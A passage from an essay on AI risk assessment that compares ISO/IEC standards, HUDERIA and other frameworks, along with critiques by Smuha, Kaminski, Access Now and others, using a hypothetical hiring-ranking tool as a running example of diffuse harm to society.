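The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published three documents that companies often mention together. One of them, ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), gives guidance on managing AI risk. It adapts ISO 31000, a standard for any kind of organisation, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. These are the organisation's own objectives, so a lawsuit from rejected applicants counts as a risk to the ranking tool's maker, but the applicants' lost interviews count only if the company has made fair treatment one of its objectives.

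ISO/IEC 23894 partly corrects for this. It recommends that organisations separately assess consequences for the business, individuals and society. The assessment for society covers whether AI strengthens or weakens existing patterns of harm to different social groups. A company that followed this advice would have to consider whether its ranking tool makes it still harder for carers to return to work.

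ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. It is the only one of the three that companies can be certified against. An outside auditor checks that the company assesses risks, deals with them, keeps records and corrects its mistakes. The company must also assess how its systems affect individuals, groups and societies. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor examines the management system rather than approving each product. A certified company can therefore sell a ranking tool that penalises career gaps, provided it has followed its procedures and accepted the remaining risk.

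Certificates still have some value. An employer choosing between two suppliers can learn from a certificate that one of them has somebody in charge of AI risk and a process for handling complaints, but would be wrong to infer more than that.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, explains how to carry out the impact assessment. An organisation describes the system, its data, its intended uses and its foreseeable misuses, then identifies who could benefit and who could be harmed. It also decides in advance which uses are sensitive enough to need closer scrutiny, and repeats the assessment when something important changes. The standard includes a template but no formula for scoring the answers. It covers effects on society much better than Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment does. But two competent assessors could complete the template for the same product and reach different conclusions, and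 the standard has no rule for deciding which of them is right.

### Rating harm to rights, democracy and ethics

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a method called HUDERIA in November 2024. The name refers to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method supports the Council's treaty on AI but is not binding, so governments can adapt it or use another method to meet their treaty obligations.

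An assessment has four parts. Assessors first study the system's context to find the main risks and decide how much further work they need to do. They consult the people the system may affect. They then rate the potential harms and write a plan for dealing with them. In the plan, they try to avoid a harm before they consider reducing it, restoring what people have lost or paying compensation.

The ratings use four variables. *Scale* is how serious the harm is, *scope* is how many people it reaches, *reversibility* is how fully those people could return to their earlier position, and *probability* is how likely the harm is. The first three resemble the severity test in the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

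HUDERIA's separate ratings for scale, scope and reversibility are more informative than a single severity rating. An officer using the Australian grid has to rate both a small harm to many people and a grave harm to a few on the same five-level scale. A HUDERIA assessor could record that one lost interview is low in scale, that the ranking tool's scope is very wide, and that a carer who misses ten years of experience will never get them back. The assessment can therefore include diffuse and long-term harms, but the assessor still has the difficult task of weighing a wide scope against a low scale.

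The answer on scope also depends on who does the assessment. The company could count applicants at several hundred employers, while a single town council would probably count only its own applicants. The method explicitly covers democracy, but it measures scope by counting people, which doesn't fit very well with an interest that everyone shares.

In *Ethical risk for AI* (2024), David Douglas, Justine Lacey and David Howard define an ethical risk as one that may cause one stakeholder in an AI system to fail in a responsibility to another. Assessors would therefore start with the people involved and what they owe one another. The ranking tool's maker owes employers an honest account of what the scores mean. Recruiters owe applicants fair consideration, and may fail to give it if they never look below the top twenty names.

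This definition separates ethical risk from legal and reputational risk. If the tool treats carers unfairly and no journalist finds out, the company's reputation is safe, but the ethical risk still existed. The definition also shows who should act, unlike a score of six or 33. Assessors can still rate the probability and severity of each failure as usual.

It works less well when no one in particular is responsible. Each of the twenty employers that reject the same applicant may have treated them reasonably, and none obviously owes the applicant a varied labour market. An assessor could argue that the company does, since only it knows how many employers use its scores, but this claim about what companies owe to society needs a moral argument before anyone can enter it in a risk assessment.

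### The tools compared

The tools that deal most explicitly with society tend to have the weakest consequences. Canada's questionnaire has no question about harm to society at large, yet its result changes what a department must do. The NIST, ISO/IEC and Council of Europe tools all include society, but let organisations or governments decide what happens after a bad result.

| Tool | Who fills it in | Unit assessed | Time horizon | Distribution or accumulation | Result published? | After a bad result |
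|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | Federal department | One system and the decisions it supports | From brief to perpetual effects of a decision | Distribution between groups, but not accumulation across users | Yes | Stricter duties, but no automatic ban |
| NIST framework | Any organisation, voluntarily | The organisation and each system | Short or long, as the organisation chooses | Both possible, with no fixed test for accumulation | No duty | The organisation decides |
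| ISO/IEC 23894 | Any organisation, voluntarily | The organisation's AI risks | Set by the organisation | Existing patterns of harm to groups | No duty | The organisation decides |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation, with an outside auditor for a certificate | Management system | Continuing, with repeated audits | Through the required impact assessment | Certificate usually, assessment rarely | Corrections for faulty procedures, or no certificate |
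| ISO/IEC 42005 | Developer or user of a system | One system and its foreseeable uses | The system's life cycle | Groups and societies, with no fixed measure of accumulation | Optional | The organisation decides |
| HUDERIA | Public body or company, as governments arrange | One system in its context | The system's life cycle, with a rating for reversibility | Number and kinds of people affected, but no separate rating for accumulation | Depends on national rules | Plan to avoid, reduce, restore or compensate |
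| Douglas, Lacey and Howard's account | Developers and others with a stake | Responsibilities between people | Not fixed | Only where somebody owes a responsibility for it | No duty | No set consequence |

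## The case for risk assessment and the reasons for its spread

Officials don't have time to examine every AI system closely. The AI Act's list of uses, Canada's points system and Australia's grid all help them decide which ones to examine, and defenders of risk assessment regard this as its main advantage. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) argues that the approach gives governments clear priorities, directs scarce resources to the most dangerous products and can weigh a technology's benefits against its dangers. Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, wrote the paper with support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association.

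Risk assessment can help an authority find many more harmful products with the same number of inspections. Suppose an authority can inspect 50 of the 1,000 hiring products on its market, and 30 of the 1,000 discriminate seriously. If it chooses at random, it can expect to find one or two of the 30. If a risk assessment places all 30 among the 100 most suspect products, and the authority chooses its 50 at random from those, it can expect to find 15. But if the assessment does not account for the kind of harm these products cause, and none of them reaches the top 100, the authority will find none and would have done better to choose at random from the whole market.

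Excessive legal duties waste companies' limited time and can also do harm, for example by leaving a hospital without an accurate diagnostic tool. EU treaty law requires the Union to do no more than is necessary to achieve its aims, which is partly why the AI Act matches the duties it imposes to the level of risk.

Leaving companies alone and letting people sue them for any damage, an obvious alternative, works badly for many AI harms. A mother whom the ranking tool puts in 300th place will probably never learn her score. If she does, she has to show that she would otherwise have got the interview, and one lost interview may be worth less than her lawyer's fee. Carers who will be missing from senior posts in 2040 can't sue today because the harm to them hasn't happened yet.

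An assessor can investigate a harm without anyone having sued over it. By comparing shortlisting rates for ten thousand applicants with and without career gaps, the company could discover that its tool deprives carers of several hundred interviews, even if nobody could name one carer who lost an interview because of it. This is probably the best argument for using risk assessment on diffuse harms in particular. The method inherited its focus on populations from insurance, and that focus is an advantage here.

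### Leashes instead of guardrails

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for *management-based regulation* of AI, in which the law requires each company to look for the risks of its own products, plan how to reduce them, carry out the plan and keep it up to date. They call this approach a leash. They think guardrails, their term for fixed rules about how companies must build AI or what it may do, suit the technology badly because its uses are so varied and change so quickly. Regulators already use management-based regulation for food and chemical plants, which differ too much for one set of detailed rules.

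A fixed rule against using an applicant's sex, for example, would not stop the ranking tool from penalising career gaps. Coglianese and Crum make the same point about race, since a model can use postcodes as a proxy for it. They add that a blunt ban can prevent developers from finding the bias.

One of their cases is a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car's software detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before the car hit her but could not determine what she was. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have called for more testing at night. Another case is social media. They propose that companies anticipate damage to users' mental health and collect reports of it after release, though they acknowledge that it is difficult to establish what caused the damage to any one person.

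Their evidence that leashes work comes from other industries. They cite a study that found reductions in toxic air pollution in US states with laws on prevention planning, and another that found fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to adopt safety plans. They also admit that success is not guaranteed and that companies may comply only superficially unless somebody audits them. They accept fixed rules where a problem is well understood, such as a requirement that chatbots refer people who ask about self-harm to a crisis line.

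The two studies are encouraging, but they concern harms that researchers could count. There is no comparable count of how far a hiring tool weakens equality in the labour market. Coglianese and Crum think leashes are most useful for hidden and ill-defined harms, because companies would have to define and search for them. That seems right, but a company that would rather not find such a harm can search lazily, and an auditor would have trouble proving that it had.

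### A defender who thinks the AI Act is not risk-based enough

Ebers supports the risk-based method but objects to how EU legislators applied it, mainly because they fixed the high-risk categories in advance instead of assessing actual systems. Even software that only removes duplicates from a dataset may need an exemption to avoid the high-risk rules. A robot that talks to elderly people in care may fall outside those rules even though it could affect their mental health.

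Ebers also argues that little evidence supports the Act's risk categories. When the Commission proposed the Act, it conceded that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on a public consultation. He also thinks the Act gives too little weight to benefits. Under EU medical device law, a manufacturer can justify a risk by showing that the benefit is greater, as when an opaque model makes more accurate diagnoses than a transparent one. Ebers finds no clear equivalent in the AI Act. He believes the Commission can correct much of this through guidelines, standards and changes to the high-risk list.

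Some of these criticisms are fair, but it is hard to provide evidence of slow harms before regulating them. In 2021 nobody could have produced data on what ranking software would do to carers' careers by 2040. A leash helps because a company that has to look for harm produces some of the missing evidence itself. The two approaches differ in degree, since Ebers also wants regulators to keep monitoring systems and revise their classifications, and Coglianese and Crum would still use cost-benefit analysis to decide which systems need a leash.

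Ebers thinks the method works best on problems that people can quantify, and asks whether other techniques, such as enforceable individual rights, would suit the rest better. He is particularly critical of the Act's rules on the systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models. He writes that regulating these risks "has nothing in common with" risk-based regulation as he understands it, because they concern effects on society as a whole rather than the probability of a particular harm. Many critics of the method would agree with him that it doesn't fit harms to society, but would disagree about whether that is a reason to regulate such harms less or differently.

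### How common risk tools are

Writers on AI ethics often assume that risk assessment is the dominant practical tool. The available counts support a narrower claim.

In *Putting AI ethics to work*, Ayling and Chapman (2021) collected 169 documents on AI ethics from 2016 to 2020 and discarded those that only stated or discussed principles. This left 39 practical tools, which they classed as 16 impact assessments, 16 audits and seven technical or design tools. They then recorded which methods each impact assessment used.

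| Method | Impact assessments using it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Checklist or questionnaire | 16 |
| Risk assessment | 10 |
| Governance process | 7 |
| Participation by people outside the project | 5 |
| Procurement process | 5 |
| Baseline study of conditions beforehand | 1 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 1 |
| Expert committee | 1 |
| Life-cycle assessment | 0 |
| Measurement of change | 0 |

Every impact assessment used a checklist or questionnaire, but only four of the 16 audits did. The ten risk assessments make up about a quarter of the 39 tools, but the real share may be higher because the categories for audits did not include risk assessment. Nearly all the tools were for organisations to assess themselves, and only five had an external element, such as a certificate or a public register. The sample is small and entirely in English, and the authors had to judge which tools were audits because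 the documents use the term loosely.

*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) found a different mixture. The researchers searched in 2021 as a practitioner might, identified 57 candidates and selected 27 toolkits. Eleven included open-source code and twelve included documentation, but only two included checklists. Technology companies helped produce 16 of the 27. These figures show that much of what companies call AI ethics is software for testing models, but they can't be used to estimate how common each type of toolkit is, because the researchers chose the toolkits for variety.

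*A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest recent count of tools for trustworthy AI. On 17 July 2025, 938 were listed in the catalogue of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Most were technical or procedural, and educational tools were the least common. The procedural group combines risk management with documentation standards and template policies, so the count gives no separate figure for risk assessment.

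Risk assessment is used alongside software toolkits and documentation. It is better established where someone has to judge a whole system before use. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a paper on responsible AI (RAI) in companies, notes that aids for spotting harms are often checklists or impact assessments, and gives Microsoft's template as an example.

Popularity is also poor evidence that a tool works. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) reviewed 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools. Most of the evaluations were small qualitative studies of usability. Few examined effectiveness, which the researchers define as a causal link between using a tool and its intended outcome. An employer might find a bias questionnaire clear and quick to complete and still reject just as many carers. Berman and colleagues suggest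 that AI ethics could borrow from education research, which has spent decades developing standards for testing whether a new curriculum improves learning.

### Why the method spread

Risk assessment spread partly because it offered a procedure for applying ethical principles. Governments, companies and institutes have published more than 80 sets of AI ethics principles since 2016, according to Papademas and colleagues. The principles mostly agreed on matters such as fairness, transparency and privacy, but *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) notes that they have remained difficult to put into practice. An engineer who is told that her product must be fair still doesn't know what to do, and a list of questions gives her somewhere to start. *A Typology of AI Ethics Tools, Methods and Research* (2019) drew on 425 sources to translate five broad principles into requirements for systems. *A Question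 Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity* (2025) describes a bank of 293 risk questions that researchers in Australia aligned with the country's ethics principles.

Organisations also had people who knew how to do this work. Privacy impact assessments, which borrowed from environmental ones, appeared in the mid-1990s, and EU data protection law later adopted a version of them. Financial auditors had international standards, and investors were already asking companies about their social and environmental records. A company could add AI to the duties of its existing risk and compliance staff.

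Risk scores suit the way organisations make decisions. An executive can compare a risk scored at six with one scored at twelve, ask for the higher score to be reduced, and then sign off the assessment. A written discussion of how a product might affect equality is much harder to sign off.

The method also spread through legislation. By mid-2024, according to Ebers, risk-based elements had appeared in a declaration by 28 countries at the Bletchley AI summit, a G7 code of conduct, the Council of Europe's treaty, Canada's directive and a Brazilian bill. Some influence is documented, although similar laws alone don't prove that legislators copied one another. The AI Act adapts the OECD's definition of AI, and the EU sought an approach compatible with the Act when it negotiated over the Council of Europe treaty. However, Ebers finds large differences in what these documents mean by "risk-based",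 so the term may have spread more than the method.

Only some of these reasons justify using risk assessment. One good reason is that it lets inspectors concentrate on dangerous products, provided the ranking is accurate. Another is that an assessor can detect harm across a population even when no individual could prove it in court. Companies' risk departments and similar laws in neighbouring countries help explain its spread, but they would exist even if the assessments were worthless. The need for a procedure justifies having one, though not necessarily a scored questionnaire. Requiring a signature makes somebody accountable for the score but doesn't make it more accurate.

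### The harms that suit an organisation

Organisations that choose tools for convenience may look only for the harms that are convenient to find, and there is some evidence of this. Papademas and colleagues found many tools for fairness and transparency but very few for environmental damage, and concluded that tools exist for "what is easiest or most demanded". In the toolkits that Wong and colleagues studied, the language of harm usually referred to people outside the company, while the language of risk often referred to the company's own finances and reputation. *The ethico-politics of design toolkits*, which draws on earlier surveys, argues that most toolkits treat ethics too narrowly to change much.

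Environmental impact assessments left out social and cultural effects, so practitioners developed *social impact assessment* in the 1990s to cover them. Ayling and Chapman report that it has remained uncommon, largely because social change is hard to define, predict and measure, and because the law seldom gives such assessments much force. The makers of AI tools almost always borrowed the questionnaire from these traditions, but they mostly left out the baseline studies and public participation that might have revealed a slow change in who gets hired.

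Defenders can argue that an imperfect procedure is better than principles nobody applies. Ebers accepts that risk assessment does not deal well with conflicting values or with harms that nobody can quantify, but he sees this as a reason to add other rules rather than abandon the method. Ayling and Chapman criticise the tools but still think they can provide reliable evidence for decisions if there is proper oversight. A procedure is also easier to correct than a principle because its gaps are easier to see. Canada's officials, for example, could add a question about proxies once they noticed that their form lacked one.

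This reply is convincing for harms already on the form. A company that tests for bias because a questionnaire requires it does more for carers than one that only publishes a statement about fairness. For a harm missing from the form, a completed assessment could be worse than none, because it may reassure an employer who would otherwise have asked questions. There are too few studies of effectiveness to know how often that happens. A department could find out for its own ranking tool by comparing how many carers it interviews before installing the software and two years later.

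## The case that risk assessment overlooks harm to society

Such a comparison would show what the software did to the department's own applicants. It would reveal little about the interest that everyone, including people who will never apply, has in living among equals. Some critics would keep risk assessment and add safeguards for interests like this one, while others think risk is the wrong place to start.

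### Why a sum of individual harms can be too small

Smuha, who would keep risk assessment, starts by asking whose interests are harmed. If a company's hiring tool wrongly rejected carers, the company could compensate each of them for their lost interviews, but everyone else would still have lost a labour market that treats people equally.

Her other examples are perhaps clearer. When a campaign uses personal data to manipulate voters, the result affects the whole electorate, including people on whom the campaign had no data. When officials decide cases on the advice of software they don't understand and, because of a backlog, have no time to check, nobody can properly answer for the legality of the decisions. People who never deal with those officials still depend on them to obey the law.

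Harm to society may in principle be a sum of individual losses, since each resident has a small stake in democracy. The usual assessment would still be incomplete, because an assessor who lists the people a system processes and estimates the harm to each will leave out everybody else. The losses of those left out also depend on the condition of an institution, such as the courts or the labour market, so somebody has to study the institution before estimating any of them.

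### Why victims rarely go to court

EU law relies heavily on people to enforce their own rights, and Smuha gives three reasons why this fails to protect society. One is the *knowledge gap problem*, in which people don't know that a system has harmed them or can't prove it, like a mother who never learns the score a system gave her. Another is the *threshold problem*, in which people know about the harm but it is too small to justify the cost of a legal case.

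The *egocentrism problem* arises when people waive their own rights by consenting to a practice that benefits them but may harm others who never consented. An applicant with an unbroken career, for example, might happily agree to be scored. A company can also use what it learns from one person's data to target someone else. EU data protection law lets certain organisations complain on people's behalf, but these organisations must still show that somebody's rights were infringed.

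Risk assessment avoids part of this difficulty, since an assessor can look for harm without waiting for someone to sue. Smuha objected that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act judged each system in isolation, by the harm it might do to people's health, safety or rights, and ignored what might happen when many organisations used similar systems for years.

### Three mechanisms from environmental law

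Pollution raises similar problems. A factory in one city may harm people in another, and perhaps none of them has a strong legal case. Legislators responded by treating a clean environment as an interest of society and protecting it in ways that don't require an injured plaintiff. Smuha would adapt three of these protections for AI.

One is *public oversight*. In the EU, a project likely to have significant environmental effects needs an assessment before approval, and the public can comment on it. Similarly, a council that wanted the ranking tool would have to assess its effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law before buying it. It would publish the assessment and invite comments. Once the tool was in use, independent auditors could examine it, and the public could read at least their conclusions.

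Another is *public monitoring*. The European Environment Agency gathers independent information about the state of the environment, and Smuha suggests that a new or existing agency could do the same for AI's effects on society. Such an agency might track how many carers across the whole labour market get interviews, which no single employer can see. She admits that the rule of law is harder to measure than air pollution, but points to existing indices that break it down into more concrete parts.

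The third consists of *procedural rights* that people can use without proving personal harm. Under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty, anyone may request environmental information from public authorities without giving a reason. Members of the public can also comment on environmental decisions and challenge unlawful ones. With similar rights over AI, a carers' association could obtain the council's bias tests and go to court if the council had skipped its assessment. The Aarhus rights are weaker in practice than in the treaty's text. In 2017 the committee that oversees the convention found that the EU itself did not fully comply with the rules on access to justice.

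Legislators have since dealt with some of Smuha's objections. Article 27 of the adopted Act requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights, and Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a regulator about a suspected breach. However, a complaint must still allege a breach, and the Act does not create a monitoring body equivalent to the European Environment Agency. Of the three mechanisms, monitoring would probably help most with the ranking tool, because only monitoring would produce figures for the whole labour market.

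Smuha wants more risk assessments, with a wider scope and published results, and she welcomed the proposal's public enforcement. She accepts that the comparison with pollution is imperfect, and environmental assessments have also had trouble with cumulative effects. She adds that many harms to society are not specific to AI, so a law that doesn't mention AI may sometimes be the better remedy.

### Lawful AI with cumulative effects

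*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade, builds on Smuha's argument. It concerns AI products that are lawful and work as intended, but gradually change what millions of people see, how they interpret it and what they do. The agency calls these informational, cognitive and behavioural risks, and expects them to reinforce one another. In one of its examples, a user's video feed becomes harmful although no single video causes the problem. The user pauses on a video about weight loss, and the platform's software treats the pause as interest and shows more extreme videos and less medical advice.

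Suppose people with career gaps click on part-time jobs slightly more often than others do, so software that ranks job vacancies shows them more of these jobs. Each suggestion is reasonable and easy to ignore. After ten years, though, the software may have helped move many carers into lower-paid work.

According to the National Board of Trade, several EU laws come close to covering diffuse and long-term social harms. Product safety law covers harm to mental health, but in practice only where the harm is concrete, immediate and attributable to a product. The AI Act bans manipulation that causes significant harm, which leaves out most ordinary recommendations. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess risks to society but sets no clear threshold at which the cumulative effects of lawful content require action. Separate authorities supervise products and platforms, and none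 is responsible for long-term effects on society.

The agency wants regulators to treat recommendation, engagement-maximising and addictive design as central risks under the Digital Services Act, and to apply the AI Act's ban on manipulation consistently. It also wants better access to company data for research and supervision. It does not propose a new law, but it asks for EU legislation to recognise collective risks to society as a separate category, which would be difficult without amending existing law.

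The agency says the evidence is stronger than people often acknowledge, and cites a 2012 experiment on 61 million people that found effects on voting. That experiment tested messages on a single election day, so it supports the claim that platforms can influence behaviour more strongly than the claim that lawful AI slowly changes a society. The agency acknowledges that researchers still dispute the size of effects such as filter bubbles, and that there is little evidence of any effect on trade.

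Regulating these harms also carries a danger, because a regulator with the power to correct what a population believes could do more damage to democracy than the software. In the National Board of Trade's comparison of the EU, the US and China, only China has extensive powers to act against lawful but socially harmful content, and it exercises them through state control that the agency considers incompatible with democratic values. The agency's own proposals are much more limited. It would extend mandatory assessments of systemic risk to more areas, and would want a thorough impact assessment before the EU introduced any new measure.

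### Kaminski's "policy baggage"

These remedies all assume that risk assessment is a suitable tool applied too narrowly. Kaminski doubts that the tool is neutral. She argues that legislators who describe AI's harms as risks also import *policy baggage*, her term for habits from other fields.

Risk assessors tend to assume that people will use the technology. Kaminski describes an algorithm that US health systems and insurers used to select patients for extra care, with past costs as a proxy for medical need. Because Black patients generated lower costs than equally ill white patients, the algorithm reduced the number of Black patients it identified by more than half. The researchers who discovered this in 2019 recommended choosing a better proxy rather than ending the practice. Kaminski calls this attitude *techno-correctionist*, a term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. An assessor of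 the ranking tool would likewise ask how to make the scores fairer, and might never ask whether employers should rank people by software at all. Australia's guidance is a partial exception because it tells officials to consider solutions without AI.

Risk assessment also tends to favour harms that people can count. The US nuclear regulator, for example, declined to consider terrorist attacks on the grounds that nobody could quantify the risk. Adding up harms and benefits can also hide a severe loss to a few people behind a modest gain for many. In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski (2023) adds that harms to dignity, autonomy and equality are not naturally suited to risk regulation.

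Risk regulation can also present political choices as technical ones. When US regulators had to infer from animal studies how much of a dangerous substance people could safely eat, they chose a factor of one hundred. Kaminski regards this figure as a policy decision, though it looked scientific. Canada's 15 per cent deduction for safeguards is a similar choice. The AI Act leaves private standards bodies to work out much of what its requirements mean in practice, so engineers may end up settling disputes about fairness that voters and judges have not.

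Finally, risk regulation usually does not compensate the people it fails to protect. A carer who missed out on ten interviews because of a company's hiring model gains nothing when the company improves it. Lawsuits can provide compensation, and they also show regulators what is going wrong. Without lawsuits, rules can become outdated, and regulators who rely on companies to help update the rules may end up serving the companies' interests.

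Kaminski would therefore use a wider range of tools, including bans, licences that allow a system only under certain conditions, thresholds for shutting a system down, a right to contest decisions, and liability for damage. The AI Act has some of these, including bans, but it has no compensation scheme.

She still supports risk regulation. She has argued for impact assessments and accepts that lawsuits are poorly suited to many AI harms. She thinks well-designed risk regulation should include both precaution and liability. Her criticism is therefore less radical than it first appears, and applies mainly to the light version of risk regulation, in which a company assesses its own product and few outsiders see the result.

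### Four models under one name

Kaminski traces part of the dispute to a confusion between at least four models of risk regulation.

| Model | Origin | Aim | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative assessment | US agencies, 1960s–1980s | Measure a risk and weigh it against costs | Limits on toxic chemicals | Neglects what nobody can measure |
| Democratic oversight | National Environmental Policy Act, 1969 | Let the public examine a project before it starts | A Washington State bill on AI in government | Usually happens once and need not change the decision |
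| Allocation of resources | Hampton report, 2005 | Concentrate enforcement on the greatest risks | EU AI Act | Sharp boundaries between levels |
| Enterprise risk management | Companies' internal practice | Find and reduce risks continuously | NIST framework | Outsiders may never see the results |

People who ask for an "impact assessment" can therefore want quite different things, and a law that satisfies some of them may disappoint others. Smuha wants democratic oversight, whereas the "leash" that Coglianese and Crum propose is closer to enterprise risk management backed by law.

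More public oversight could weaken internal risk management, because a company that has to publish every problem it finds may look less hard for problems. A US bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, contained a compromise. Companies would have kept their full assessments private, while the Federal Trade Commission published an annual report and a database with selected information from them. This would work fairly well for the ranking tool if the database showed how many employers used it, because the public could then see how far its scores had spread.

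### Rights regardless of the level of risk

Some civil society groups object to the idea of an acceptable risk to people's rights. Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé (2021) make this case in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, published by the digital rights organisation Access Now shortly before the Commission proposed the AI Act. They accept that risk assessment is useful when a company evaluates threats to its own operations. But they think it is a mistake to let a company weigh its interests against other people's rights, especially as it will be tempted to play down the risks of a product it wants to sell.

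Their model is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over their data and imposes duties on whoever uses it. Some of those duties depend on the level of risk, but data protection authorities have said that people keep their rights even when the risk is low. The AI Act, by contrast, lets a provider sell the ranking tool once the residual risk is "acceptable".

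Access Now would require a human rights impact assessment for every AI system in the public and private sectors. Any organisation that wanted to develop or use a system would have to show that the system did not violate human rights. Access Now would ban systems that are incompatible with those rights, such as biometric mass surveillance. This approach would avoid the problem of legislators mistakenly classing dangerous systems as low-risk. One of the article's examples is software that guesses people's gender from their faces. Many people consider it trivial, but it systematically misclassifies transgender people.

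Even so, the article accepts that some form of risk assessment could help decide what should follow from the human rights assessment. The wider movement conceded more. In November 2021, 115 organisations signed a statement on the AI Act. Its first demand, as listed in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*, is for a coherent and flexible approach to risk. A later appeal, Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, calls for all deployers of high-risk systems to publish a fundamental rights impact assessment and involve the people affected. Legislators granted part of this in Article 27 but left out most private employers.

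A rights-based approach deals well with some diffuse harms. Collecting slightly more personal information than the tool needs can breach the GDPR, even if each applicant minds very little. The approach is weaker where no single act breaches a right, as with the software that suggests part-time jobs to carers. Smuha similarly argues that a harm to society often has no single corresponding right. People have sometimes used human rights to protect society, as in the *Urgenda* climate case in the Netherlands, but courts typically still want proof of harm to individuals.

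### Harm without a wrongdoer

Suppose the company that makes the ranking tool trained it on accurate records, tested it carefully and told employers honestly what the scores mean. Each employer bought it because thousands of people applied for every vacancy and competitors were hiring faster. Recruiters start at the top of the list, as most people would. Twenty employers still reject the same carer, and if one of them stopped using the software, her prospects would hardly improve.

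On a structural view, the harm comes from how reasonable decisions combine and may have no single cause, so a search for a careless company or a biased recruiter will miss it. Smuha calls this the problem of *many hands* and finds it at three levels: among the firms that build parts of a system, the staff of an organisation that uses it, and all the organisations that use it.

This is a problem for her own definition of harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest. If nobody did anything wrong, then on a strict reading the carer suffered no harm, which is hard to believe. It seems better to ask whether the carer's interest deserved protection, because answering that doesn't require finding someone at fault. But it doesn't settle who should put things right.

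Legislators could change the arrangement rather than the product, for instance by limiting how many large employers in one region can rely on the same scoring model. To choose a sensible limit, someone would have to estimate how carers would fare with and without it. That is a risk assessment of a labour market instead of a product, so the structural argument changes what people assess more than it removes the need to assess. The assessment would also need a fair comparison with human recruiters. If most of them already distrust career gaps, twenty separate human decisions may not help the carer much either.

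### Conflicting rights, bans and public consultation

Defenders of risk assessment can point out that rights conflict. To find out whether the ranking tool is biased, an employer may need sensitive data about applicants' health or ethnicity, which sets privacy against non-discrimination. The EU Charter allows proportionate limits on many rights. Governments have to weigh such interests even if they call them rights, whether or not anyone can express the result in numbers. But this doesn't answer Access Now's narrower point, because weighing one person's rights against another's is different from letting a company weigh them against its profits.

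Risk and rights are also less opposed in EU law than slogans suggest. Vargas and De Gregorio argue that the EU's digital risk regulation increasingly rests on constitutional values, such as fundamental rights and democracy, rather than on scientific evidence. I-CONnect's *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* notes that the Digital Services Act and the AI Act both introduced a concept of systemic risk that extends to "society as a whole". This answers the complaint that risk regulation can't include society, but it strengthens Kaminski's complaint about political choices, because deciding what counts as a risk to democracy is a political choice.

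Bans also require some estimate of danger. Legislators who want to prohibit facial recognition in the street, but not on a phone that recognises its owner, need a view of what each system does to people. The precautionary principle would let them act on weaker evidence, but they would still need some. The exceptions are practices that are wrong in themselves. A person who objects to social scoring on principle does not need to know how often the scores are inaccurate. Hiring software is a harder case because banning it could also harm applicants. Without the ranking tool, the council would still have 3,000 applications to deal with, and a tired recruiter might read only the first fifty.

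Wide public participation takes time and money. Kaminski, who sympathises with it, thinks that continuous public oversight throughout a system's life would be extremely expensive. She also warns that consultation can overburden the communities most likely to suffer from AI. If thirty councils each consulted the public about the ranking tool, the company could send a representative to every meeting, while carers would struggle to attend even one. The company's representatives might soon be the only participants who knew the procedure well. A single national assessment, to which each council added only its local circumstances, would cost less and leave carers with only one meeting to prepare for.

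## Can probability and severity be measured?

Even a single national assessment of the ranking tool would have to estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. The AI Act prescribes no method for calculating either. Gasiola and colleagues show that probability and severity each have several reasonable interpretations, which can give very different results for the same system. An organisation that assesses its own product can pick the interpretation that makes the risk look smallest, which Gasiola and colleagues call *risk hacking*.

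### Rare per score, almost certain per year

Gasiola and colleagues use a weather forecast to show that a probability means little until somebody specifies the event. A 40 per cent chance of rain may mean that it rains on 40 per cent of days like this one. It may also mean that rain will fall for about 40 per cent of the day, in which case some rain is nearly certain, or that it will fall on 40 per cent of the region.

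Suppose 500 employers each use the ranking tool to score 2,000 applications a year, and one score in a million ends somebody's career. For any particular applicant the danger is negligible. But if the scores are independent of one another, the chance that the tool ends at least one career during the year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

where p is the chance of harm per score and n is the number of scores. With ten million scores, it is above 99.99 per cent. A provider that wants a low rating will naturally prefer to talk about single scores.

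The yearly figure is flawed too, because it cannot rise much further once it is close to 100 per cent. A tool that ends ten careers a year then looks about as risky as one that ends ten thousand. The expected number of harms, n × p, preserves the difference. If one score in a million ends a career, it gives one career for a million scores and ten for ten million. It is usually more useful for a diffuse harm, provided somebody counts the scores at all 500 employers and the harms don't reinforce one another.

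The choice of event also affects ratings on a grid. The Australian officer judged it "unlikely" that carers would miss out on interviews because of the tool, which led to a score of six. If the event is that at least one carer misses an interview during the year, "almost certain" fits better, and with the same "moderate" severity the score becomes 15, a High. The officer could object that one missed interview is only a "minor" harm, which would lower the score to ten, a Medium. Either rating is defensible if the probability and severity describe the same event, but someone who sees only the final score can't check that they do.

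### Harms that nobody has observed

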